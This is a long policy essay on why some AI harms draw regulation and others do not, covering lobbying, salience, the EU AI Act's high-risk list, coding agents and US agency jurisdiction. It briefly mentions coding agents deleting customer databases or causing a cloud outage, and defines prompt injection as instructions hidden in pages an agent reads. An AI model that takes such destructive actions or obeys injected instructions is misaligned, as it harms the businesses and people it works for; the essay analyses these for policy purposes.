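Public alarm comes in bursts. Between bursts, much of what legislators and agencies learn about AI comes from company lobbyists, trade associations, unions and charities. These sources cover harms unevenly, because some groups find it much easier to organise than others.

### Who organises

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because whoever acts bears the cost while everyone shares the gain. Suppose a proposed rule would cost five companies $20 million each and save ten million customers $20 each, and a $1 million campaign would be certain to decide the matter. Any one of the companies would gain by paying for the whole campaign, because it would save $20 million, but a customer who paid for it would save only $20. She could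 give a dollar instead, but it would not change the result, and if other people paid she would get her $20 anyway. So the companies campaign, the customers don't, and the rule fails even though it would save customers twice what it would cost the companies.

Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when they can offer members something outsiders can't have, such as a union's legal help. On this theory, a handful of AI developers should take part in every debate and their hundreds of millions of users in very few. Campaigners like Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death, are harder to explain. One could argue that bereaved parents are also a small group with a strong interest, because each has as much at stake as any company, but defending the theory this way makes it hard to refute.

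### Who pays and who gains

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, put more weight on individuals who take up a cause. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a few gain and everyone else bears a small cost, as with a subsidy to one industry, he expected the beneficiaries to lobby and hardly anyone to resist ("client politics"). When a few bear the costs and many gain a little, those few should usually win unless an entrepreneur, such as a campaigner, a journalist or an ambitious politician, mobilises the public against them ("entrepreneurial politics"). When both sides are small and have much at stake, two organised groups fight ("interest-group politics"). When costs and benefits are both widely spread, no group has much reason to lobby, and a proposal advances only if it becomes generally popular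 ("majoritarian politics").

New rules on six AI subjects would fall roughly as follows.

| Subject of the rule | Who would mostly pay | Who would mostly gain | Wilson's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | A few chatbot companies | Children and parents | Entrepreneurial |
| Hiring algorithms | Software vendors and employers | Job applicants | Entrepreneurial |
| Data centres | Developers and technology companies | Neighbours and electricity customers | Interest-group over sites, entrepreneurial over bills |
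| Coding agents | A few large developers | Firms that use the agents, and those firms' customers | Entrepreneurial |
| Model supply chains | Hosting sites, or everyone who uploads a model | Everyone who uses a model downstream | Entrepreneurial or majoritarian |
| Orchestration tooling | Many firms and volunteer programmers | Many firms and their customers | Majoritarian |

Several of these placements are doubtful. Employers are numerous, but they have strong associations, and civil-rights groups and unions speak for some applicants, so hiring is close to interest-group politics. The type for model supply chains depends on how a legislature writes the rule. A duty to scan files would fall on a few hosting sites, while a duty to document training data would fall on thousands of hobbyists. Orchestration tooling could become a case of client politics if a law required companies to buy gateways,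 because the few firms that sell them would profit while their customers each paid a little more.

Companion chatbots and coding agents are the same type in Wilson's table, yet legislators have passed many laws on the first and far fewer on the second. Wilson would say that policy entrepreneurs took up the issue of chatbots. His table helps identify where an entrepreneur is needed, but not predict where one will appear.

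### Issues few voters follow

In 1986 the political scientist William Gormley proposed that the politics of regulation depend on how salient and how technically complex an issue is. He named four patterns after the places where he imagined the decisions being made. In hearing room politics, the issue is prominent and laypeople can follow it, so politicians and citizens' groups dominate. In operating room politics, the public is watching but the issue is technical, so specialists do the work. In board room politics, the issue is difficult and few people care about it, so company executives and senior officials settle it. In street-level politics, the issue is simple and obscure, so junior officials handle it as routine.

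| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Hearing room: companion chatbots, data-centre sites | Operating room: hiring algorithms, electricity pricing for data centres |
| **Low salience** | Street level: none of the six | Board room: coding agents, model supply chains, orchestration tooling |

Chatbots belong in the "hearing room" category only because anyone can have an opinion on whether a child should have an artificial girlfriend. Whether a particular safeguard works is a hard research question, though legislators have mostly not treated it as one. Hiring algorithms are certainly complex, since people must first agree on how to measure discrimination, but it is less clear that many voters think about them. The placement of data centres is the most certain. Fortune (2026) cites a March Pew survey in which about a third of Americans said that data centres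 do more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life.

The three technologies are in the board room because few voters would recognise their names. The placement of coding agents is the least certain, because many people worry about AI taking programmers' jobs. That worry could make coding agents well known without drawing attention to harms such as deleted databases or leaked passwords.

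Gormley had already tested part of this idea on American regulators of electricity, gas and telephone companies. *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation* combined data on 51 commissions with interviews of 284 advocates, executives and regulators in 12 states. Citizens' groups were effective on technically simple issues. Officials who represent consumers, such as a state's attorney general or consumer counsel, were effective on issues that did not divide consumers. Gormley later recalled in *Alternative Perspectives on Intergovernmental Relations* that one or both kinds of advocate had been very active in three quarters of the states.

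If the same pattern holds for software, orchestration tooling suits an official advocate but not a citizens' campaign, because it is hard to understand and nearly all its users want connectors that don't leak their data. An attorney general can sue over unsafe software, but business users have no close equivalent to a consumer counsel, who takes part in one electricity case after another.

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, he studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject that most voters ignore. He found that organised managers largely got the rules they wanted because they lobbied skilfully and legislators deferred to their expertise. He thought both mattered more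 than campaign donations. Parties had little reason to learn a subject that would win them no votes. Business had more difficulty getting its way on executive pay, which does anger voters.

He uses "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to the average voter relative to other political issues, which is narrower than how easily a harm comes to mind. For example, many people can picture a deepfake without basing their vote on the issue.

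Some later evidence complicates his rule, because publicity does not always hurt business and other groups can also benefit from quiet bargaining. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) reviews cases from several countries. Swiss business lost public votes on immigration and executive pay, but won a highly publicised vote on inheritance tax after persuading people that the tax would put small firms out of business. In Denmark, powerful unions did well out of quiet bargaining.

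### Waiting for complaints

Even an official who wants to serve the public has to find out what is going wrong. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for trouble itself by examining a sample of what agencies do. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because patrols take time and mostly find nothing, while a legislator who answers an alarm earns the gratitude of whoever raised it. Legislators still have to decide whether to respond to an alarm, and Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew far less about why individual legislators intervene.

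An agency that supervises companies faces a similar choice, and for AI most have relied on alarms. The difficulty is that a complaint requires a victim who notices the harm, traces it to a product and is willing to say so. These invented figures show how much that can distort the picture:

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Victims who notice | 80% | 40% |
| Of those, victims who identify the product | 50% | 25% |
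| Of those, victims who complain | 25% | 2% |
| Complaints | 10 | 2 |

The agency gets five times as many complaints about harm A as about harm B, although there are 100 cases of A and 1,000 of B. If inspectors checked a random 2 percent of the cases of each and recognised what they saw, they would find 2 cases of A and 20 of B.

Parents and artists can often tell when AI has harmed them, which makes it easier for them to complain. A parent who finds her son's conversations with a chatbot on his phone knows which company made the chatbot and has a strong reason to speak out. Artists often recognise their own style in a generated picture. Three illustrators sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, and one of them, Karla Ortiz, testified to a Senate subcommittee that July. Job applicants find it harder to identify the harm because employers rarely disclose in a rejection letter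 that software made the decision. But Derek Mobley, who said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers using Workday's software, sued the company in 2023, and a federal judge later let other older applicants join his age discrimination claim.

A firm harmed by faulty tooling has more reason to keep quiet. If a connector sends a wholesaler's price list to all its customers, the wholesaler may not know whether the fault lay in the model, the connector or its own settings. Its contract probably caps what it can recover, and the vendor may offer a refund in return for confidentiality. Going public would also show the wholesaler's customers that it can't keep information confidential. A private settlement suits both parties but leaves later buyers unaware of the problem.

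No one knows how often this happens, because faults that stay confidential leave no public record. Such faults can also become public. American states require companies to tell people when certain personal data leaks, and security researchers publish flaws partly because it builds their reputations. Large buyers can demand better terms or switch vendors without a regulator's help. So silence from business users is weak evidence either way about whether their tools are safe.

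### Who has set the AI agenda

Research on AI politics gives some support to each of these accounts, though no study tests them against one another. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether Congress follows the public by comparing weekly counts of Twitter posts from 2017 to 2019. The data included about 4.9 million public posts tagged #AI and 1,477 posts about AI from members of Congress. When public posts rose by one standard deviation, roughly the size of an ordinary fluctuation, members of Congress wrote about 1.5 more posts than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. The increase was 20 percent for posts about AI and the economy and 13 percent for posts about ethics, though the result for ethics could have been due to chance.

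Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general but had no special influence on AI ethics. The second conclusion is less secure, because Congress posted on ethics only about twice a week, so the study could have missed a real effect. The public in the study is people who tag their posts #AI, and many of them sell it. The change in posts over the three years is more informative. Ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of what Congress posted on AI, while its share among the public rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Somebody other than this public seems to have brought ethics to Congress. Academics and advocacy groups are the obvious candidates, but Schiff didn't measure their activity.

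Hearings show more directly whom legislators choose to listen to. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She writes that the technology industry overwhelmingly dominated them, but her list of 21 witnesses is more mixed. She classes eight as solely technology industry and three more as partly industry. Three others represented media companies or their trade associations, and they made up most of the witnesses at a hearing on journalism. Most of the rest were academics. Nobody on the list testified as a parent or job applicant, or represented a business that had bought AI software.

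Leach's better evidence is that senators repeated what witnesses had said. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, though current systems could not. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for what she called precision regulation, meaning "establishing rules to govern the deployment of AI in specific use cases" rather than regulating the technology itself. A legislature that took her advice would focus on uses such as hiring or elections and give little attention to the components that all uses share. But Leach chose the quotations herself, and the senators may have held these views before any witness spoke.

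In Sweden, a different elite, academics, wrote the most newspaper opinion pieces about AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 such pieces in leading newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and charities and similar groups 10. Academics and company staff co-wrote the other four. Most of the academics' pieces stressed some risk, but only three of the politicians' did. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term dangers, which shows how much one person can shape a small debate. However, opinion pages favour people who can write and have a professional title, and Sweden's main AI law came from the EU.

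In the newest of these studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded 10,452 comments as too short, about four fifths of them from individuals, and removed other material such as mass mailings, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses sent 709 of these, more than any other group. But comments from universities and from civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of equal length.

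Tran and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information, at least through public comments. It is less of a problem for Culpepper's argument, because companies have less need to cite anything if officials defer to their expertise. Firms may also save their best information for private meetings. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so an agency that receives a comment with few citations from a software company may get the legal argument from its association.

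### Lobbying and campaign money in 2026

Spending to influence AI policy has grown quickly. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

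The AI specialists' lobbying spending started from a low base. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter, up from $360,000 a year before, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000. Meta spent $7.1 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that in the second quarter Anthropic spent $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, spent $420,000 in the first quarter, more than triple its spending a year earlier. This increase came as local opposition to its members' projects was growing, which Wilson would expect when both sides have much at stake.

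The subjects that companies disclose are more useful here than the totals. Axios found that in the first quarter OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure, while Meta, Google and Microsoft all listed children's online safety and copyright. Anthropic's second-quarter list included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). So the companies are talking to officials about security, which few voters have asked them to do. The filings don't show what they asked for, and the labels can mislead. "Supply chain risk" in Anthropic's first-quarter filing came from its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, not from concern about tampered weights.

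Election spending is on a larger scale than lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a *New York Times* report that Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI in 2026. That is more than nine times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in the first quarter. Culpepper found donations unimportant on obscure subjects, but AI as a whole is no longer obscure. When voters are paying attention, a company has to worry about who wins office as well as whom it can persuade afterwards.

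AI interests can fund opposing sides of an election. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who made AI regulation central to his campaign for Congress, lost a Democratic primary in June. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* reports that super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections) with AI backing had spent millions of dollars both for and against him. Politicians also have their own reasons to take up AI. A Democratic consultant told NOTUS that ambitious politicians love "running towards the light". Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has introduced bills on children's chatbots and AI pricing, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, campaigned for governor on protecting children from chatbots. These politicians are entrepreneurs in Wilson's sense, and they have chosen subjects that voters already understand.

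Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who used to develop computer games, told NOTUS that Congress relies on "silos of expertise" and that colleagues listen to members with a technical background. A colleague, Kevin Hern, called AI an area where Congress has "quite a deficiency". If a few members know the subject and the others defer to them, interest groups can gain a good deal of influence, with less publicity, by informing those few.

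### Expert rules or captured rules

Low salience seems to help companies, but it may also be good for policy. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once voters care about an AI issue, policy on it comes to depend on their feelings about the economy, the president or big technology companies instead of on its merits. Some rules need precision, and he thinks a slightly wrong version can be worse than none. He wants technical experts from industry and from groups that favour regulation to settle these rules before the public takes an interest. He admits that this delays the public's say, which troubles him. He also warns companies that if they block every compromise, their opponents will have good reason to stir up the public.

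Lavertu's *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* gives this view some support. It compares American laws passed between 1947 and 1992 with polls on the country's most important problem. Congress gave agencies less discretion on subjects that the public regularly named, though it also tended to insulate the agencies it created in those areas. Lasting concern predicted this much better than concern in the year a law passed. Specialists therefore had more freedom on subjects that drew less public concern. But a company that expected to win an agency over would also want the agency to have discretion. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI makes this kind of capture more likely because the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

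Both readings predict that a small circle will write detailed rules with little publicity, so finding such a circle settles nothing. Nor does agreement between a rule and what companies asked for, since good engineers inside and outside a company often want the same thing. Counting the comments that an agency cites would not help much either. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of such citations came with no change to the binding text. More useful evidence would come from places where the two readings predict different things:

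| What to observe | If experts are in control | If companies are in control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineers and companies disagree | The rule sometimes follows the engineers | The rule nearly always follows the companies |
| Costs of complying | The leading companies bear a real share | Smaller rivals and customers bear most of it |
| Officials' sources of information | They run tests and demand records | They rely on what companies choose to send |
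| A scandal leads to new rules | Independent engineers find them cruder than the old ones | Independent engineers find them better than the old ones |

The last row would be the most informative because it compares rules on the same subject before and after the public started paying attention. The comparison still depends on finding engineers who don't work for the companies concerned, and many of the best-informed people in AI work for those companies.

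There may be no rules to compare for orchestration tooling and model supply chains, because a subject can get so little attention that nobody writes any. If companies were blocking rules, one would expect to find abandoned drafts and lobbyists who opposed them. If nobody had raised the subject, there would be few drafts, comments or mentions in lobbying reports. The public would have no rule either way, but where nobody had raised the subject, a single well-informed official might be enough to change that.

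## How legal categories and agency remits leave some systems out

An official who notices an overlooked danger can act on it only with powers the legislature has already granted, and those powers usually reflect an older judgement about what was dangerous. If a statute lists the uses it covers, the list is limited to what its drafters could foresee, and later guidance and inspections follow the list. Dividing agencies by sector, such as medicine or transport, also leaves gaps, because each agency knows its own industry well but none is responsible for a tool that every industry uses.

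The EU's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Employers, banks and police forces were already using software to screen applicants, score borrowers and recognise faces, and critics could point to people it had harmed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that AI agents came into wide use only after the Act had passed.

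### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act bans some AI practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for others such as chatbots and deepfakes, and barely regulates the rest. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called the provider, must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The AI Omnibus postponed these duties, so none of them applies yet.

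Article 6 contains two routes into the high-risk group. One covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, if the AI is the product or a safety component of it and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas:

1. Biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance or reading emotions.
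2. Critical infrastructure, including road traffic, water, energy and digital networks.
3. Education, such as deciding admissions and marking exams.
4. Employment, such as recruiting and managing workers.
5. Essential services, such as welfare benefits, credit scores, health insurance and emergency calls.
6. Law enforcement, such as judging the reliability of evidence.
7. Migration, asylum and border control.
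8. Justice and democratic processes, such as assisting judges or influencing elections.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list of uses within each area is exhaustive. For example, the high-risk list includes software that scores people's personal finances but not software that scores companies from their balance sheets. A provider can also exempt a listed system that does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people.

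Classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system stays on the list even if a person approves every decision, because that approval does not change its purpose. Apart from the exemption for minor work, nobody estimates the risk of an individual product. Legislators estimated the risk once for each use, and officials then focus on the listed uses. The part of the draft guidelines on Annex III, for example, runs to more than 140 pages.

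### Where a coding agent stands

Writing and repairing software is not a listed use, so an ordinary coding agent is not classed as high-risk. A program that only ranks job applicants for an online shop is classed as high-risk, but the agent that repairs the shop's checkout page is not, even though it may be able to delete every customer record.

An agent can enter the category in several ways. The draft guidelines and the amended Act would probably classify these invented products as follows:

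| Product | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sold only for writing and repairing software | No | No listed use |
| The same agent, also advertised for ranking job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use |
| An assistant sold for any office task, without consistent limits | Yes | Its purpose includes any listed use it could foreseeably serve |
| A coding agent that a recruitment firm adapts to screen CVs | Yes | The firm changed the purpose and takes on the provider's duties |
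| Several agents that collect, summarise and rank applications | Yes, as one system | Together they serve a listed use |
| An agent that runs inside a waterworks to prevent dangerous faults | Yes | It is a safety component of critical infrastructure |

The third row matters most for the general assistants that large AI companies sell. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are high-risk because users could apply them to anything. The European Commission's draft guidelines would classify a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless the provider's materials consistently limit its use. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on interpretation. EU AI Regulation Decoded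 (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

This approach would bring many agents under the high-risk rules, but for a reason unrelated to software. A coding agent could be classified as high-risk because its seller failed to rule out using it to screen job applicants, and its ability to wipe a database would not affect the decision. The seller could get the agent out of the category by excluding recruitment and the other listed uses throughout its materials, without making the agent any less likely to wipe a database.

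Critical infrastructure is the listed area closest to what coding agents do. It includes digital infrastructure, but McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's note, calls the area "a narrow gateway" because the system must be intended as a safety component. The European Union's 2026 amendments exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that writes billing software for a water company would therefore fall outside this area. One that writes the software controlling chlorine levels is a harder case, because a mistake could poison people but the agent may never run in the plant.

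Some makers of orchestration tooling have a further exemption. A company that supplies tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs to comply, but suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The exemption is understandable because volunteers would struggle to meet this duty, but developers build many agents from free frameworks and connectors.

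### Duties that come through the model

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but in its FAQ answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the position that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover them. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people therefore apply to agents. Since August 2026, its disclosure rules have also applied to agents that deal with people or generate content.

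The company that makes the underlying model has further duties if the model carries "systemic risk". Under the Act, a general-purpose model carries this risk if its capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause serious harm across the EU. When classifying a model, the Commission can consider how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. The company has to assess and reduce the model's risks, including those that arise when other companies build agents on it.

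Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers who follow a voluntary code of practice must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. They must test the model with tools attached, as part of an agent that takes many steps towards a goal, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must restrict the model or hold back its release.

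These duties are substantial and apply to the models behind many leading coding agents, but they are aimed at large harms. They plainly cover a model that could help criminals break into thousands of companies, but probably not an agent that wipes one shop's customer records, even if this happens to a different shop every week. Such harm could add up to a large loss without any single case looking systemic.

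The EU AI Act assigns supervisors to coding agents. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which runs on OpenAI's models, would come under the AI Office, while a start-up's agent built on the same models would generally come under a national authority. The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines, but if a coding agent is not classed as high-risk, its supervisor has few duties to enforce.

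The amended Act also lists "Agentic AI" in a table of codes that certification bodies use to describe the technologies they are competent to assess. The code does not make any agent high-risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

### How the list can change

The drafters expected the list to become outdated, so Article 7 lets the Commission add uses by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a new use to belong to one of the eight existing areas and to pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to the risk from uses already on the list.

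To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria. They include how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts, what harm it has already done, how many people it could affect and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. Others are the system's benefits and how well existing EU law prevents the harm. These criteria are close to the test of neglect set out earlier, but none directly covers whether the high-risk duties would reduce the harm or what they would cost.

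Several of these criteria, particularly wide use and autonomy, would support listing coding agents. Others would support it less, because a company with good backups can often undo a deletion, and lost revenue is not a harm to health or safety. A leak of customers' personal data, though, would affect a fundamental right. But the Commission would probably never apply these criteria to coding agents, because software development is not one of the eight areas. Adding an area would need new legislation by the Parliament and the Council.

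Even a use within one of the areas may have to wait to be added to the list. According to the website, Article 7 will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, because the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains it. If that reading is right, the Omnibus delayed the quickest way to correct the list when it gave companies more time to comply.

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the listed uses every year. It has to review the areas themselves only by August 2028.

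### The 2026 review

The first yearly review appeared in May 2026 as the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026; Council document ST 9543/2026). The Commission had asked member states for their views and held a public consultation in June and July 2025, which drew 547 responses. Companies sent 150, business and other associations 93, and consumer organisations five. About a fifth of respondents suggested additions or questioned whether the list needed new areas. The Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the list.

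Its staff also sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 10 percent concerned regulated products such as medical devices. After setting aside hypothetical harms and cases that the disclosure rules would cover, the staff looked more closely at about 30 percent of the incidents. Two thirds of these involved banned or similarly abusive practices. The other third, roughly 380 incidents, seemed to belong to one of the eight areas in Annex III.

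The review does not discuss agents, coding assistants or orchestration tooling. The closest topic it covers is one member state's suggestion to ban AI systems intended to create or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws already addressed this but marked it for monitoring. Several respondents also wanted the infrastructure area to include more than safety components, and the Commission promised to monitor that too.

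The sorting method made the review unlikely to find a missing area. If a coding agent had deleted a company's data, the incident would have matched none of the eight areas, and staff would probably have set it aside at the first stage, along with incidents properly covered by other laws. The method was consistent with the review's legal scope, which excluded the areas themselves, but it means that the absence of coding agents from the findings is not evidence that they cause little harm.

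The evidence was also a year old by publication, so it does not include a 13-hour cloud outage in December 2025 that Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, attribute to Amazon's coding agent Kiro. And because the OECD's database draws mostly on news reports, a fault that a company settles quietly would not appear in it.

The Commission proposed no change to Annex III. Most member states that replied thought it was too early for changes because the high-risk rules had not yet started to apply. The review found that the bans might not cover AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, but the Parliament had backed a ban on such systems two months earlier.

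The list excludes some frightening systems as well as obscure ones. One member state and many respondents raised therapy and companion chatbots, which are about as salient as any AI product. The Commission found that most therapy chatbots fit no listed use either, and decided to gather more evidence. It wrote that the threshold for a new entry is "not merely technological novelty or public concern" but a comparable, demonstrable risk. Frightening harms can still prompt a new statute, as sexual deepfakes did within months, while obscure ones are left until the review.

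### Whether agents need different rules

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. The accuracy requirement assumes that someone can tell whether an output is correct. This holds for face recognition but not for an agent that allocates housing while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention. The cybersecurity rules name familiar attacks, such as tampering with training data, but not prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Human oversight depends partly on a stop button, which does little once an agent has made an irreversible payment.

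They find similar difficulties with privacy and fairness. Privacy safeguards suit a dataset that a company assembles before launch better than an agent that collects information as it works. The Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights leaves out many high-risk uses, including hiring by private employers. It also happens only periodically, although an agent's behaviour may change with use.

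The contrary view is that the EU AI Act deliberately has no separate category for agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a summary of a working paper he wrote with eight colleagues, Smith (2026) argues that the Act regulates systems by what they do, whatever their design. An agent with the same model and tools would face the full high-risk duties if it screened CVs, but only disclosure duties if it summarised meeting notes. A single rule for all agents would impose the same duties on both uses.

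Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, make a broader case for regulating uses. Systems that predict who will repay a loan or do well in a job share a purpose, so they raise similar questions of fairness and explanation. Generative models have no such common purpose, and their dangers vary with the use. A model can produce unsuitable content when writing children's stories, leak client information when drafting legal documents, or introduce security flaws when writing software. Rules for the whole technology tend to depend on things that are easy to measure, such as computing power, which reveal little about these dangers.

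Smith also lists eight other EU laws that may apply to agents, including data protection law, rules for the financial sector and the Cyber Resilience Act. Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026. So agents have had some regulatory attention outside the AI Act, which a count of AI-specific statutes would leave out.

These laws also leave gaps. Data protection law puts duties on the shop that loses customers' personal data, whether or not the agent caused the loss. A revised product liability directive, which applies from late 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. But it compensates individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the shop's owner couldn't use it to recover the value of her records. She would have to rely on her contract with the seller, which may cap her claim.

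The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that the Act covers agents and think some of its high-risk requirements fit them badly. Smith even concludes that a high-risk agent cannot comply today if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. Gardhouse and Oueslati mainly want technical standards and guidance written with agents in mind, rather than a new law. The academic paper behind their article focuses on high-risk agents that run on a systemic-risk model, so most of its criticism concerns duties that an ordinary coding agent never has to meet.

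Neither argument settles whether the list of uses is complete. Smith argues persuasively that "agent" would be a poor legal category because it would include harmless assistants. But changing software in live systems is itself a use, so legislators could list it without regulating every agent. Whether they should depends on how much harm agents cause by making such changes and how much of it companies already prevent. An entry broad enough to cover every programmer's assistant would impose large costs and do little to improve safety.

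### American agencies and a faulty coding agent

American regulators mostly divide their work by sector or by type of harm. Wang and Barocas note that, before ChatGPT, they had spent years applying sector rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. No federal agency has general responsibility for coding agents, so jurisdiction depends largely on where a fault causes damage.

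| Damage from a coding agent's mistake | Main federal authority | Who would answer to it first |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital exposes patient records | Department of Health and Human Services | The hospital and its contractors |
| An insulin pump gives the wrong dose | Food and Drug Administration | The pump's manufacturer |
| A car's brakes respond late | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | The carmaker |
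| A bank's payments fail | Federal banking regulators | The bank, and sometimes its technology supplier |
| An online shop loses its order history | None with a specific duty | Usually nobody, unless the seller misled the shop or acted unfairly |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to regulating the last case. It can act against a company that deceives customers about what its agent can do. It can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It has sometimes extended this protection to small businesses. State attorneys general have similar powers. But the FTC does not approve software before sale, and a seller that is honest about an unreliable product may have broken no rule. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal government's main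 source of advice on software security, generally can't order a private company to fix its product.

Dividing the work this way has advantages. The Food and Drug Administration knows far more about insulin pumps than a general AI regulator would, and holding the manufacturer responsible gives it a reason to test any code before using it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But each agency sees only part of a tool's record. Suppose one coding agent causes 60 serious failures in a year, divided evenly among six agencies, and each agency opens an inquiry once it has 25 reports of the same fault. Each receives ten reports, so none investigates, though a single agency receiving all 60 would have opened an inquiry after the first 25.

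The EU's AI Office is better placed to see the whole pattern because it directly supervises many of the largest providers. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision will have to report serious incidents to it, and makers of models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty. Neither duty covers a coding agent built on a less powerful model and sold only for writing software, so the AI Office would have to learn of the agent's failures from complaints or news reports.

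## Measuring the gap between attention and risk

Individual cases can show how alarm turns into law, but anyone can find a few cases that fit a theory. A fairer test compares attention with risk across many subjects, as the EPA's staff did in 1987. The closest equivalent for AI, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), compares 684 federal documents with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each part of the economy is to each kind of AI risk.

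### What the federal documents cover

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, orders and guidance at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hung and colleagues used federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or an enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, had already classified them for its AI Governance Map, which covers more than 1,000 documents, most of them American. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document from 1 to 3 on 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy.

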